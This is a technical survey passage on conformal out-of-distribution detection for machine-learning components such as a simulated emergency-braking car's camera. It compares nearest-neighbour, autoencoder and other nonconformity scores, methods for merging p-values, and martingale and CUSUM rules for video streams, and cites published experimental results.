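A memory-bank detector for cars and other machines with learned components, published in 2024, keeps only representative training images. The selection algorithm picks an image at random, sets aside all the images within a chosen distance of it, and repeats until none are left. It then tries swapping the chosen images for others and keeps the swaps that bring the training images closer to their nearest representative. For an emergency-braking car, this reduced about 2,000 training images to 141 "memories".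 The selection took about 10 minutes, compared with 3 hours to train a variational autoencoder on the same data.

The nonconformity score is the distance to the closest memory, so k = 1 and the two neighbour scores are the same. The distance is based on structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches in two images. The detector uses a version that obeys the triangle inequality so that it can skip many comparisons. For example, if an input is 2 units from memory A, and A is 10 units from memory B, then the input is at least 8 units from B, so B can't be the closest.

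The closest memory also helps to explain an alarm, because the system highlights the pixels where the input differs most from that memory. In one case, the training images had only shown cars ahead, and the highlighted pixels outlined a cyclist.

Full conformal prediction, which refits the score for every new input, is also more practical with neighbours than with an autoencoder. Cherubin and colleagues store each normal example's k smallest distances to the others. When a new input arrives, they measure its distance to every example. If it is closer to an example than that example's k-th neighbour is, its distance replaces the k-th stored distance. With 10,200 normal images, computing the stored distances takes about 100 million distance calculations, done once. Each new input then takes 10,200 calculations instead of roughly 100 million, and the p-values are identical to those from refitting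 from scratch.

### What the reference set may contain

An inductive detector must search for neighbours only in the proper training set, for both calibration examples and new inputs. If the search included the calibration set, each calibration example would be at distance zero from itself, which would make the scores worthless, as the software description *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) notes. Excluding each example from its own search removes the zeros but doesn't restore the exact guarantee, because calibration examples could still be neighbours of one another, while a new input could never be a neighbour of theirs.

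An engineer might add the calibration images to the stored examples after calibration, so as not to waste them. With average distance as the score, this can't raise the false-alarm rate. Extra stored examples can only bring an input's nearest neighbours closer, so new scores fall and p-values rise. The higher p-values also lower the detection rate.

Reconstruction error, by contrast, can rise when a stored point is added. In the worked example, the two neighbours of (5.5,0) average to the point itself, so its error is 0. Adding a stored point at (5.5,1) replaces one of them and raises the error to about 2.3 with the neighbours' mean, or to about 0.98 with the weights that minimise the error.

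Scores that depend on the other inputs in a test batch also break the guarantee. Suppose 90% of normal images are at distance 10 from their neighbours and 10% are at distance 1. A detector divides each distance by the average for its batch, and treats a large calibration set as one batch. The calibration average is about 9.1, so the highest calibration score is about 1.1. In a test batch of two, an image at distance 10 paired with one at distance 1 scores 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so the detector flags it. This happens to 9% of normal images, even if ε is 5%. The same problem arises if the detector estimates its covariance matrix from the test batch or searches for neighbours in it.

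### Ship tracks and time series

Laxhammar and Falkman's trajectory detectors depend heavily on how distance is defined. Guo and Bardera (2018), in *SHNN-CAD+*, give the formulas for the most complete of their whole-track detectors, which scores an observed track by adding up its distances to its k nearest stored tracks. To compute each distance, the detector finds the closest point on the stored track to every point on the observed track, then takes the largest of these gaps. This measure, the directed Hausdorff distance, has no parameters and works for tracks of different lengths.

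This distance also works for a ship that is still moving. As the track grows, the largest gap never decreases. Laxhammar and Falkman point out that a score with this property keeps the false-alarm probability at ε even if the detector checks the track repeatedly. If a partial track crosses the threshold, the complete track must cross it too, so repeated checks can't add false alarms.

Guo and Bardera criticise the distance for ignoring the order of the points. A ship that follows a normal route in the wrong direction has a distance of zero from that route. Their version compares each point only with points at a similar position along the other track, which also reduces the computation.

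Comparing whole tracks can hide a short deviation in a long voyage. Laxhammar and Falkman therefore proposed a detector in 2012 that slides a window along the track, computes the local outlier factor of each segment and uses the highest value as the score. In their 2015 paper on the inductive method, they applied a similar score to vessel tracks and found that the alarm rate matched the chosen level. The tracks had no labels, so this experiment couldn't measure the detection rate.

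Ishimtsev and colleagues group each value in a single series of measurements with the values just before it, treat each group as a point, and score it by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. With a fixed proper training set, this is ordinary inductive conformal detection. Their preferred version replaces old training examples and old calibration scores as new data arrive. The calibration scores then come from different training sets, and Ishimtsev and colleagues say only that they expect guarantees similar to those of the fixed version.

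Ishimtsev and colleagues also tested whether conformal p-values improve on a simple rescaling of the same distances. On the Numenta benchmark, a perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. In one configuration, the p-values scored −34.0 and the rescaling scored −54.9, both worse than never raising an alarm. The researchers attributed this to false alarms. When they suppressed repeated alarms for a while after each one, the scores rose to 56.8 and 54.9, so most of the improvement came from this rule rather than from the p-values.

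### Counting labels instead of measuring distance

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* computes its score from the neighbours' labels rather than from a distance or a reconstruction error. For each layer of a classifier, Papernot and McDaniel find the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to the input's. The score of a possible label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. They convert each score into a p-value using 750 or 850 calibration examples, depending on the dataset. The input's credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so a low credibility means that no label fits well.

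Flagging inputs whose credibility (the highest p-value across labels) is at most ε keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε. For a normal input, the true label's p-value is at most ε with probability at most ε, and the credibility is at least as large as that p-value. This guarantee requires adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of each p-value, which the published formula does not do.

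The score detects disagreement among a point's neighbours but can miss that the point is far from all of them. Suppose the left-hand cluster in the worked example has label A and the right-hand one has label B. The point (5.5,0) has one neighbour of each label, so both labels score 1. The point (1000,0) has two neighbours with label B, so B scores 0 and the point looks completely normal. Real networks have many layers, and an OOD image is less likely to have neighbours that agree in all of them. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, average credibility was below 10% for unfamiliar or distorted images, while the classifier's own confidence was between 20% and 50%.

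### P-values from a noise model

Niihori and colleagues obtain p-values without a calibration set. In their paper, presented in 2025, they write that deep nearest-neighbour detection lacks an established way to quantify uncertainty, although *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* had already used conformal methods with neighbours in a network's feature space.

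They assume that every image is an unknown true signal plus Gaussian noise of known variance. The test works as follows.

1. Use a neural network's features to find the k nearest normal images.
2. Choose the most central of these neighbours as their representative.
3. Measure the distance in pixel values between the new image and the representative.
4. Calculate how often noise alone would produce a distance at least this large if both images had the same true signal.

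A simple calculation in the last step is invalid because the same noisy data determined which neighbour the test uses, a problem statisticians call double dipping. The researchers correct for it with selective inference, calculating the probability only over noise patterns that would have led to the same selection. This requires tracing how the network's features, and therefore the choice of neighbours, change as the noise varies.

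For a patch from a photograph of a normal medicine capsule, the simple p-value was 0.045, which would raise a false alarm at the 5% level, but the corrected p-value was 0.394. For a patch with a defect, the corrected p-value was 0.011, so the test still detected the defect.

This approach suits small datasets because the number of calibration examples doesn't limit how small its p-values can be. The image tests used only 100 normal patches. If a conformal detector set aside half of them for calibration, its smallest possible p-value would be 1/51, or about 2%. However, the selective test assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The researchers found that the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level when the noise departed slightly from this assumption. The method doesn't yet work with features from transformers, a common type of neural network.

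A conformal p-value tests whether an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, whereas the selective p-value tests whether it has the same true signal as one particular neighbour. On a production line, where every photograph shows the same part in the same position, the two hypotheses are similar. In road images, an ordinary new scene differs from every stored scene by more than noise, so the selective test could correctly reject its null hypothesis for an in-distribution input.

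## Which score detects more, and what can no score promise?

Calibration keeps the false-alarm rate within ε even for a random score, which is useless for detection. An engineer therefore can't use calibration to choose between a VAE's divergence, a neighbour distance and other scores. That choice depends on experiments with OOD inputs, and the results vary greatly with the kind of input.

### Why no score can guarantee detection

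A score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, so many different images have the same score. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a normal image and replaces it with a particular, very different image that has the same score. The replacements are OOD, but their scores and p-values follow the same distributions as those of normal images, so the detector flags at most a fraction ε of them.

Both kinds of score can give an out-of-distribution image the same value as an in-distribution one. The KL score depends only on the encoder's means and standard deviations, so it can't distinguish two images with the same encoding. A neighbour distance measures how far an image lies from the stored examples but not in which direction.

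The detection rate can also be lower than ε, because OOD images may score lower than normal ones, as handwritten digits did in the likelihood tests by Xiao and colleagues.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for a known OOD distribution is the input's probability density under that distribution divided by its density under the distribution of normal data. This ratio changes with the OOD distribution, so no single score is best for every OOD distribution. Suppose a normal measurement follows a standard normal distribution, and a fault raises its mean to 3. With ε at 5% and a large calibration set, a detector that uses the measurement itself as the score detects 91% of these faults, but almost none of the faults that lower the mean to −3. A detector that uses the absolute value detects 85% of both kinds.

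Overlap between the distributions limits the detection rate of every score. Suppose 70% of the images from a slightly foggy road follow the same distribution as normal images, and the other 30% look different. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 5% of the first group. Even if it flags all of the second, its overall detection rate can't exceed 33.5%.

### Crafted inputs

Unlike rain or a camera fault, an attacker who knows how the score is computed can aim for a normal score. Many scores change smoothly with the pixel values, so a computer can search for changes that mislead the classifier while keeping the score low. If the search succeeds, the p-value is high and the detector accepts the image. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't protect against this, however large the calibration set is.

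Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, tested a conformal detector on crafted images. Its score works as follows.

1. Train a network on normal images to recognise how an image has changed, for example through rotation or scaling.
2. Apply several random transformations to a new image and measure the network's error in identifying each one.
3. Add up the errors.

The network learns this task only for normal images, so it should make larger errors on other images. Each calibration image gets its own random transformations, drawn the same way as those for new images, which keeps the scores exchangeable.

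Kaur and colleagues used four standard methods to make CIFAR-10 images that mislead a classifier, and tried each method against two classifiers. With five transformations per image, the detector's AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.6% in all eight cases. But the attacks targeted the classifiers, and the detector used a separate network, so the experiment doesn't test the detector against someone trying to evade it. The researchers cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten other detection methods.

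### Neighbour distance and reconstruction error in the same VAE

Calibrating with a single set preserves the order of the scores, apart from ties, so it hardly changes the AUROC. When Kaur and colleagues used one transformation per image, the AUROC for house numbers was 92.86% for both the raw score and the p-value. Researchers can therefore compare scores by AUROC without calibrating them first.

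In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026) compared two scores from the same β-VAE, which had eight hidden variables. They trained it on records of normal network connections, each with 41 features. One score was the reconstruction error, and the other was the average distance from a connection's encoding to its k nearest training encodings. The test data included new normal connections and attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or overload a server. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four training runs.

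| β | Neighbour distance, k = 1 | k = 200 | k = 5,000 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.11% | 96.76% | 97.70% | 96.78% |
| 0.00001 | 94.49% | 97.16% | 97.90% | 96.23% |
| 0.001 | 93.51% | 96.47% | 96.86% | 96.61% |
| 0.1 | 91.05% | 94.11% | 95.32% | 96.48% |
| 0.5 | 75.08% | 86.01% | 91.67% | 96.28% |

The best result for neighbour distance is 1.1 points above the best for reconstruction error, but Baptiste and colleagues found it by trying 91 combinations of β and k on the evaluation data. An engineer without labelled attacks couldn't choose the settings this way, and a poor choice would make detection considerably worse. Results for reconstruction error stayed between 96.2% and 96.8% for every β, so it is the safer choice on this dataset if no attacks are available for tuning.

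They did not test the KL divergence. With β near zero, training does almost nothing to bring the encodings close to the prior, so the KL divergence would be hard to interpret.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Researchers call an OOD input far-OOD if it is a different kind of thing from the normal data, and near-OOD if it comes from the same domain. For a network trained to recognise ten breeds of dog, a photograph of a brick wall is far-OOD and one of an eleventh breed is near-OOD.

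A detector can be almost perfect on one and weak on the other. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) tested the reconstruction error of an adversarial autoencoder, a network related to the VAE. Instead of a KL penalty, it uses a second network trained to distinguish encodings from random draws from the prior, while the encoder is trained to make them harder to distinguish.

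When the researchers trained on black-and-white handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.998 for digits on coloured backgrounds and 1.000 for photographed house numbers. They then trained on six of a dataset's ten classes and treated the other four as OOD, and the AUROC fell to 0.943 for handwritten digits, 0.840 for house numbers and 0.692 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The calibration has a flaw. The network's reconstructions are partly random, and Cai and colleagues average the error over ten reconstructions of each new image but use only one reconstruction of each calibration image. An average varies less than a single error, so new normal images tend to have fewer extreme scores than calibration images. This probably lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, but the new scores and the calibration scores aren't exchangeable, so the proof no longer applies.

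iDECODe's results also depend on the OOD images. The table shows the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The last column is a common baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score.

| OOD images | 1 transformation | 5 | 20 | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
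| LSUN (scenes) | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 60.7% | 70.3% | 73.7% | 59.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.1% | 93.8% | 97.1% | 55.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.8% |

More transformations helped in every row, but on CIFAR-100, the clearest near-OOD case, even 20 did almost no better than the classifier's confidence. On sound recordings, Kaur and colleagues reported an average AUROC of only 60.1% with 20 transformations.

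More recent scores are better but show the same pattern. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared 12 detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Their own score measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training images in each class. To compute it quickly, they check how closely the image's features align with the main direction of each class's features, giving more weight to classes to which the classifier gives a higher probability.

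The table shows the AUROC for four of these scores with ImageNet as the normal data, averaged over three classifiers. RMDS++ is based on the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the average features of each class.

| OOD images | Classifier confidence | Nearest neighbours | RMDS++ | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 70.9% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 79.9% | 76.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
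| iNaturalist (far) | 88.8% | 84.4% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 85.2% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Textures (far) | 83.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 92.0% |

With ImageNet as the normal data, nearest-neighbour distance was the best of all 12 scores on textures but only slightly better than chance on SSB-Hard. It did much better with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaging an AUROC of 92.2%, less than a point below the Vendi Novelty Score. So a neighbour score that works well with ten kinds of object may not work well with the thousand in ImageNet. All 12 detectors use the outputs or features of a trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't show where a VAE's score would rank.

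### Unfamiliar objects within a picture

Calibrating groups of inputs separately can change the AUROC, because it changes how inputs in different groups rank against each other. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studied networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The scores of familiar objects depend on the size of the box and on whether the edge of the picture cuts the object off.

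In a simplified example, half the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar objects score 10 on average in small boxes and 0 in large ones. Unfamiliar objects score 2 higher on average in boxes of the same size, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar object, in which the unfamiliar object scores higher. In half of all pairs the boxes are the same size, and the unfamiliar object scores higher in 92% of these. In a quarter of all pairs, the unfamiliar object is in a small box and the familiar one is in a large box, so the unfamiliar object practically always scores higher. In the last quarter the sizes are reversed, and it practically never does. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 92% + 25%, or 71%. Ranking each box only against familiar boxes of its own size raises it to 92%.

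Lee and colleagues sorted boxes in real pictures into eight groups, by four sizes and by whether the box touches the picture's edge. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance from the features inside a box to the nearest class average. With ε at 5% and a single calibration set for PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% across groups. Calibrating each group separately, with a further correction for size within each group, narrowed the range to between 0.8% and 7.5% and raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0%. The calibration boxes came from pictures used to train the network, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply and the rate exceeds 5% in some groups.

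At the 5% level, the complete method detected 56% of unfamiliar objects in MS-COCO and 71% in OpenImages, both OOD collections. Nearest neighbours detected 40% and 39%, respectively.

Some of this success may have nothing to do with the objects. The researchers also scored boxes that contained only background, and the AUROC for OpenImages was 73.5%. It would have been 50% if the score responded only to objects, so the score was partly detecting differences between two collections of photographs.

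### Correcting benchmark figures for luck

A benchmark estimates false-alarm rates from a limited sample of normal images, so a detector can look better than it is by chance. Novello and colleagues illustrated this by dividing 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measuring the false-alarm rate with each at ε = 10%. The rates varied around 10%, closely following the Beta distribution predicted by theory. They then devised a corrected AUROC.

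1. At every threshold, compute the share of normal test images that the detector would flag.
2. Replace each share with an upper limit, using the method behind calibration-conditional p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is below the limit at every threshold at once.
3. Redraw the ROC curve with these limits and measure the area under it.

They call the result the conformal AUROC. A second corrected measure, the conformal FPR@TPR95, applies the same limit to the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD test images.

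With δ at 1%, the correction lowered every AUROC for 18 detectors on OpenOOD, by between about 0.8 and 2.0 points. For nearest neighbours, the near-OOD AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and from 80.3% to 78.8% with CIFAR-100. Researchers often claim a new record with a lead of less than one point. The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets that are often much smaller.

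Since all the detectors in a test share the same normal images, the correction lowers their figures by similar amounts and seldom changes their ranking. It is therefore more useful to someone certifying a detector than to someone choosing between two. The correction covers only the normal images, and the detection rates still come from a finite sample of OOD images that someone chose, so the conformal AUROC isn't a lower bound on performance with other OOD inputs.

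Novello and colleagues also used OOD scores to build conformal prediction sets for CIFAR-10. They adapted each score to measure how badly an image fits each of the ten labels, calibrated it on 2,000 images and kept the labels that fitted well enough. With a permitted error rate of 1%, the sets contained an average of 1.47 labels with Mahalanobis distance, 1.48 with nearest neighbours and 1.73 with the usual score, the classifier's probabilities. With Gram, a score based on correlations among the network's activations, they contained an average of 8.34 labels. All these sets have the same coverage guarantee, but the Gram sets rule out so few labels that they are nearly useless.

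### Labelled and synthetic outliers

An engineer who has examples of OOD inputs can use them to train a score, to set k or β, or to choose between scores. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the engineer does all this before calibration and without using the calibration examples. The labelled outliers must stay out of the calibration set. With 99 calibration examples and ε at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-largest calibration score. If five of those examples are extreme outliers, the detector will miss every OOD input that scores below all five.

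Training a detector on labelled outliers can make it too specialised. Some detectors in the comparison by Kaur and colleagues were trained on images from one of the four attacks. For one of the two classifiers, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.9% on that attack but 78.1% on a different one. Another detector's AUROC fell from 83.5% on the attack it was trained on to 16.2% on a repeated version of it. iDECODe, which used no crafted images in training, stayed close to 96% on all four attacks.

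Researchers who lack real outliers can make their own. Pasarkar and Dieng chose most detectors' settings by testing on images of random noise, but warn that such images may not resemble the inputs a detector receives in use. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, create harder examples during training.

1. For each class, find the directions in which the features of normal images vary least.
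2. Start at the average of the class and move along one of these directions.
3. Stop where the nonconformity score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of held-out normal images.
4. Train the classifier to separate these artificial features from real ones.

The held-out images influence training, so the researchers reserve a second set for the final calibration. They tested the method on four near-OOD problems: digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts and eye diseases absent from training. With an uncalibrated score based on the classifier's outputs, the average AUROC was 93.5%, compared with 84.6% for the same kind of network trained without artificial outliers.

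The conformal version did much worse. It calibrates each class separately and takes the highest p-value across classes. Its best variant had an AUROC of 98.9% on the coloured digits, but on the dogs two variants scored exactly 50% and a third scored 2.4%. Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that the calibration sets were too small, since the ten breeds had only 1,394 training images in total. Small sets produce many tied p-values, which could explain an AUROC of 50%.

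They can't easily explain 2.4%, which means the detector ranked almost every familiar dog as stranger than the unfamiliar ones. Two versions also scored below 50% on the eye images, even though that dataset had 28,086 training images. The scores themselves were probably reversed, which more calibration data wouldn't correct.

### Merging two scores

Two scores can detect different inputs. Baptiste and colleagues found some normal connections that only reconstruction error classified correctly, and others that only neighbour distance did. The simplest way to use both scores is to merge them into one number, such as their sum or maximum, and calibrate that number. The merged number is a fixed score, so the guarantee holds exactly, however strongly the two scores depend on each other. iDECODe merges its transformation errors in this way.

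The scores need comparable scales, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate the sum. An engineer can divide each by its standard deviation on a third set of normal data, which must be separate from the calibration set.

Merging scores doesn't always help much. Pasarkar and Dieng multiplied a score based on the geometry of a network's features by one based on its class probabilities. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the two scores had average AUROCs of 80.5% and 80.2%, and their product had 82.8%, the best of the merged scores they compared on that dataset. With CIFAR-10, the product improved on the better of the two scores by only 0.2 points.

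### Merging p-values

When each score already has its own p-value, perhaps because two suppliers built the detectors, the Bonferroni method can merge them by multiplying the smallest of the K p-values by K. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.30 give a merged value of 0.02. Each p-value is at most ε/K with probability at most ε/K, so the probability that at least one of them is that small is at most ε, however the p-values depend on each other.

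Another valid choice is twice the mean of the p-values. To see why, let f(p) = 2 − 2p/ε when p is below ε, and 0 otherwise. For a valid p-value, the average of f is at most the area of a triangle with height 2 and base ε, which is ε. Since f is convex and never increases, the mean of the f values is at least f(ε/2) = 1 whenever the mean of the p-values is at most ε/2. The mean of the f values is never negative and averages at most ε, so it reaches 1 with probability at most ε. Twice the mean of the p-values is therefore at most ε with probability at most ε.

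With two scores, Bonferroni is always at least as good as twice the mean, because twice the smaller p-value can't exceed the sum of the two. Twice the mean is useful when many scores agree. If five p-values are all 0.02, Bonferroni gives 0.10 and twice the mean gives 0.04.

Both methods lose some sensitivity compared with merging the scores first. If two scores are identical, Bonferroni lowers the false-alarm rate to about ε/2, and the detection rate falls too. Bonferroni also needs more calibration data. With two scores and ε at 5%, at least one p-value must be 2.5% or lower to raise an alarm, which takes at least 39 calibration examples instead of 19.

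Fisher's method, which uses the product of the p-values, is valid only if they are independent. Two scores for the same image are rarely independent, since an unusually dark but normal image may score high on both. In the extreme case of two identical scores, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level raises false alarms on 9.3% of normal images. With five identical scores, the rate is 16%. An engineer can still use the product by treating it as a new score and calibrating it on a further set of normal examples.

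Taking the smaller p-value without the Bonferroni factor is also invalid. With two independent scores and ε at 5%, a normal image has two chances to be flagged, so the false-alarm rate is about 9.75%.

Choosing one score for all images by looking at the calibration set also breaks the guarantee, and the false-alarm rate rises with the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 19 calibration images, choosing between two unrelated scores gave a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Choosing among ten would give 14.1%, because the lowest of ten thresholds is likely to be low by chance. The increase is smaller with a larger calibration set.

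## Does the guarantee survive in a video stream?

The conformal guarantee covers a single new input. The simulated braking car's camera takes 20 pictures a second, each nearly identical to the last, and the detector has to decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. Detectors for video therefore combine evidence from many frames, but the guarantee doesn't hold for the usual ways of combining it.

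### Why single frames are not enough

The successful braking run lasted 140 frames. With ε at 5%, a detector that judges each frame separately would raise seven false alarms on average in such a run. If the frames were independent, only about one normal run in 1,300 would have no false alarms. Even with ε at 0.1%, about 13% of normal runs would have a false alarm, and the detector would miss more OOD frames.

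An engineer might wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If frames were independent and ε were 5%, three given normal frames would all raise an alarm once in 8,000 times. But a road sign that looks strange in one frame also looks strange in the next two. In the extreme case, where all the frames in a run have the same score, the chance that three given normal frames all raise an alarm is still 5%, the same as for one frame.

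Similar frames are also a problem in the calibration set. Suppose a frame's score depends only on which drive it comes from, and all 99 calibration frames come from one drive. A new normal drive has an even chance of scoring higher than the calibration drive. When it does, all its frames get a p-value of 1/100, so a detector with ε at 5% raises alarms throughout half of all normal drives.

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), the journal version of their 2020 paper, recommends shuffling the images before splitting them into training and calibration sets. This makes the two sets exchangeable with each other, but not with frames from a new drive.

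### Betting against normal data

A conformal test martingale combines successive p-values into a running total of evidence. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes it as gambling against the assumption that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each new p-value being small. In the power martingale, a p-value of p multiplies the total by

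κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The bet is fair because the factor averages exactly 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. That average depends on rare large wins, so the typical total shrinks by about 18% per normal input when κ = 0.5. The total grows when p-values are repeatedly small.

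Ville's inequality limits how often a fair gambler gets rich. For a total that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

probability that the total ever reaches c ≤ 1/c.

In everyday terms, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it, the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. To see why, suppose each gambler starts with 1, never borrows, and stops on reaching c. The bets are fair, so the average final total can't exceed 1. If a fraction q of gamblers reach c, they contribute at least qc to that average, so q is at most 1/c, which is one half when c is 2.

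A detector that raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start of the stream would trigger it, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The bound is somewhat conservative. For one conformal test with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) lowers the threshold from 20 to about 18.7, or to 11.2 if the test stops after 200 observations.

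A long normal period makes the power martingale slow to react. After 100 normal inputs, or five seconds of video, the typical total with κ = 0.5 is about four billionths. It then takes 15 p-values of 0.01 to reach 100, instead of the three it would take at the start of the video. The simple mixture martingale reduces this problem by averaging the totals for all values of κ between 0 and 1. An average of fair totals is also fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. Bets with κ near 1 are small and lose little, which keeps the typical mixture at about 0.12 after 100 normal inputs.

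The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule removes the problem by never letting the evidence fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + new evidence − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ cancels the evidence that normal inputs usually produce. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, 2017) notes that classical versions of CUSUM are optimal only if the engineer knows how the data will change, and proposes conformal martingales as an alternative. CUSUM also has no bound like Ville's. Because past normal data can't push the sum below zero, a normal stream has repeated chances to cross the threshold, and in general it eventually will.

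### Two detectors for the braking car

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors for the emergency-braking car in 2020. The first uses a VAE's reconstruction error.

1. Encode the frame, and draw N sets of hidden variables from the resulting distribution.
2. Decode each set into a copy of the frame.
3. Use the squared difference between the frame and each copy as a score, and convert the N scores into N p-values.
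4. Combine these p-values into a mixture martingale, starting again from 1 at every frame.
5. Feed the logarithm of the result into a CUSUM rule.

For example, if ten copies all have p-values of 0.01, the natural logarithm of the mixture is about 19. With δ = 6, the sum rises by 13 per frame and passes a threshold of 156 after about 12 such frames.

The second detector uses deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which trains a network to map normal images as close as possible to a fixed point. An image's score is its squared distance from that point. To keep the network from mapping every image to the same point, which would make the scores useless, deep SVDD leaves out the constant terms usually added in each layer and uses no activation functions with a limited range. The network produces only one score per frame, so the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames and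 compares the logarithm of the mixture directly with a threshold.

The test consisted of 200 simulated braking runs in which the rain grew steadily heavier. In 108 runs it stayed within the training range of 0 to 20, and in the other 92 it exceeded 20. Both detectors caught all 92. The table shows their false alarms and their average delay after the rain passed 20.

| Detector | N | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay (frames) |
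|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
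| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

A delay of 18.65 frames is a little under a second. At its initial speed of about 27 metres per second, the car covers 25 metres in that time. Part of the delay comes from how the test was designed. The rain rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so the first OOD frames hardly differed from normal ones, and after 18.65 frames the rain was between 2 and 9 points above the limit.

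In a second experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers a car. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 633 images without such lines and used 127 of them for calibration. They then ran 105 attacks. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 105. The attacks targeted only the steering network, and the researchers leave open how an attacker might also mislead the detectors.

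Running time limits N. The VAE detector takes about 19 ms per frame with five copies, 37 ms with ten and 75 ms with 20. The braking system takes a picture every 50 ms, so the 20-copy version is too slow, although the paper describes the running times as much smaller than the sampling time. On a faster computer, the 2022 version still took about 65 ms. Deep SVDD needs only about 2 ms. In the same article, Cai and Koutsoukos timed a ten-nearest-neighbour score that compares each new frame pixel by pixel with all 8,160 training images, and it took about two seconds per frame.

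### Ten copies of one frame

The 2020 paper claims that the N copies decoded from one frame are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent and evenly spread. The copies are exchangeable with one another, but this doesn't make their p-values independent, because every copy is compared with the same frame. If the VAE can't reproduce a traffic sign in that frame, every copy has a large error.

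If the encoder's distribution is so narrow that ten copies of a frame are practically identical, a normal frame with a p-value of 0.01 gives ten p-values of 0.01, and a power martingale with κ = 0.5 reaches 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. By Ville's inequality, a martingale should reach a value that large at most about once in ten million times. But one normal frame in 100 has a p-value of 0.01 or less, so it happens about 100,000 times as often as the inequality allows, or every five seconds on average at 20 frames a second.

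Even two identical copies make the bet unfair, because their combined factor is 0.25/p, which has an infinite average over uniformly distributed p-values.

In one normal test run, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, so the p-values fell and the evidence rose until the car had passed the sign. The 2022 article reverses the earlier claim and states that the N p-values are "not independent". It keeps the method as a heuristic and relies on CUSUM to suppress the false alarms. The logarithms for normal and OOD frames overlapped by around 32%, and Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that using them directly would cause many false alarms.

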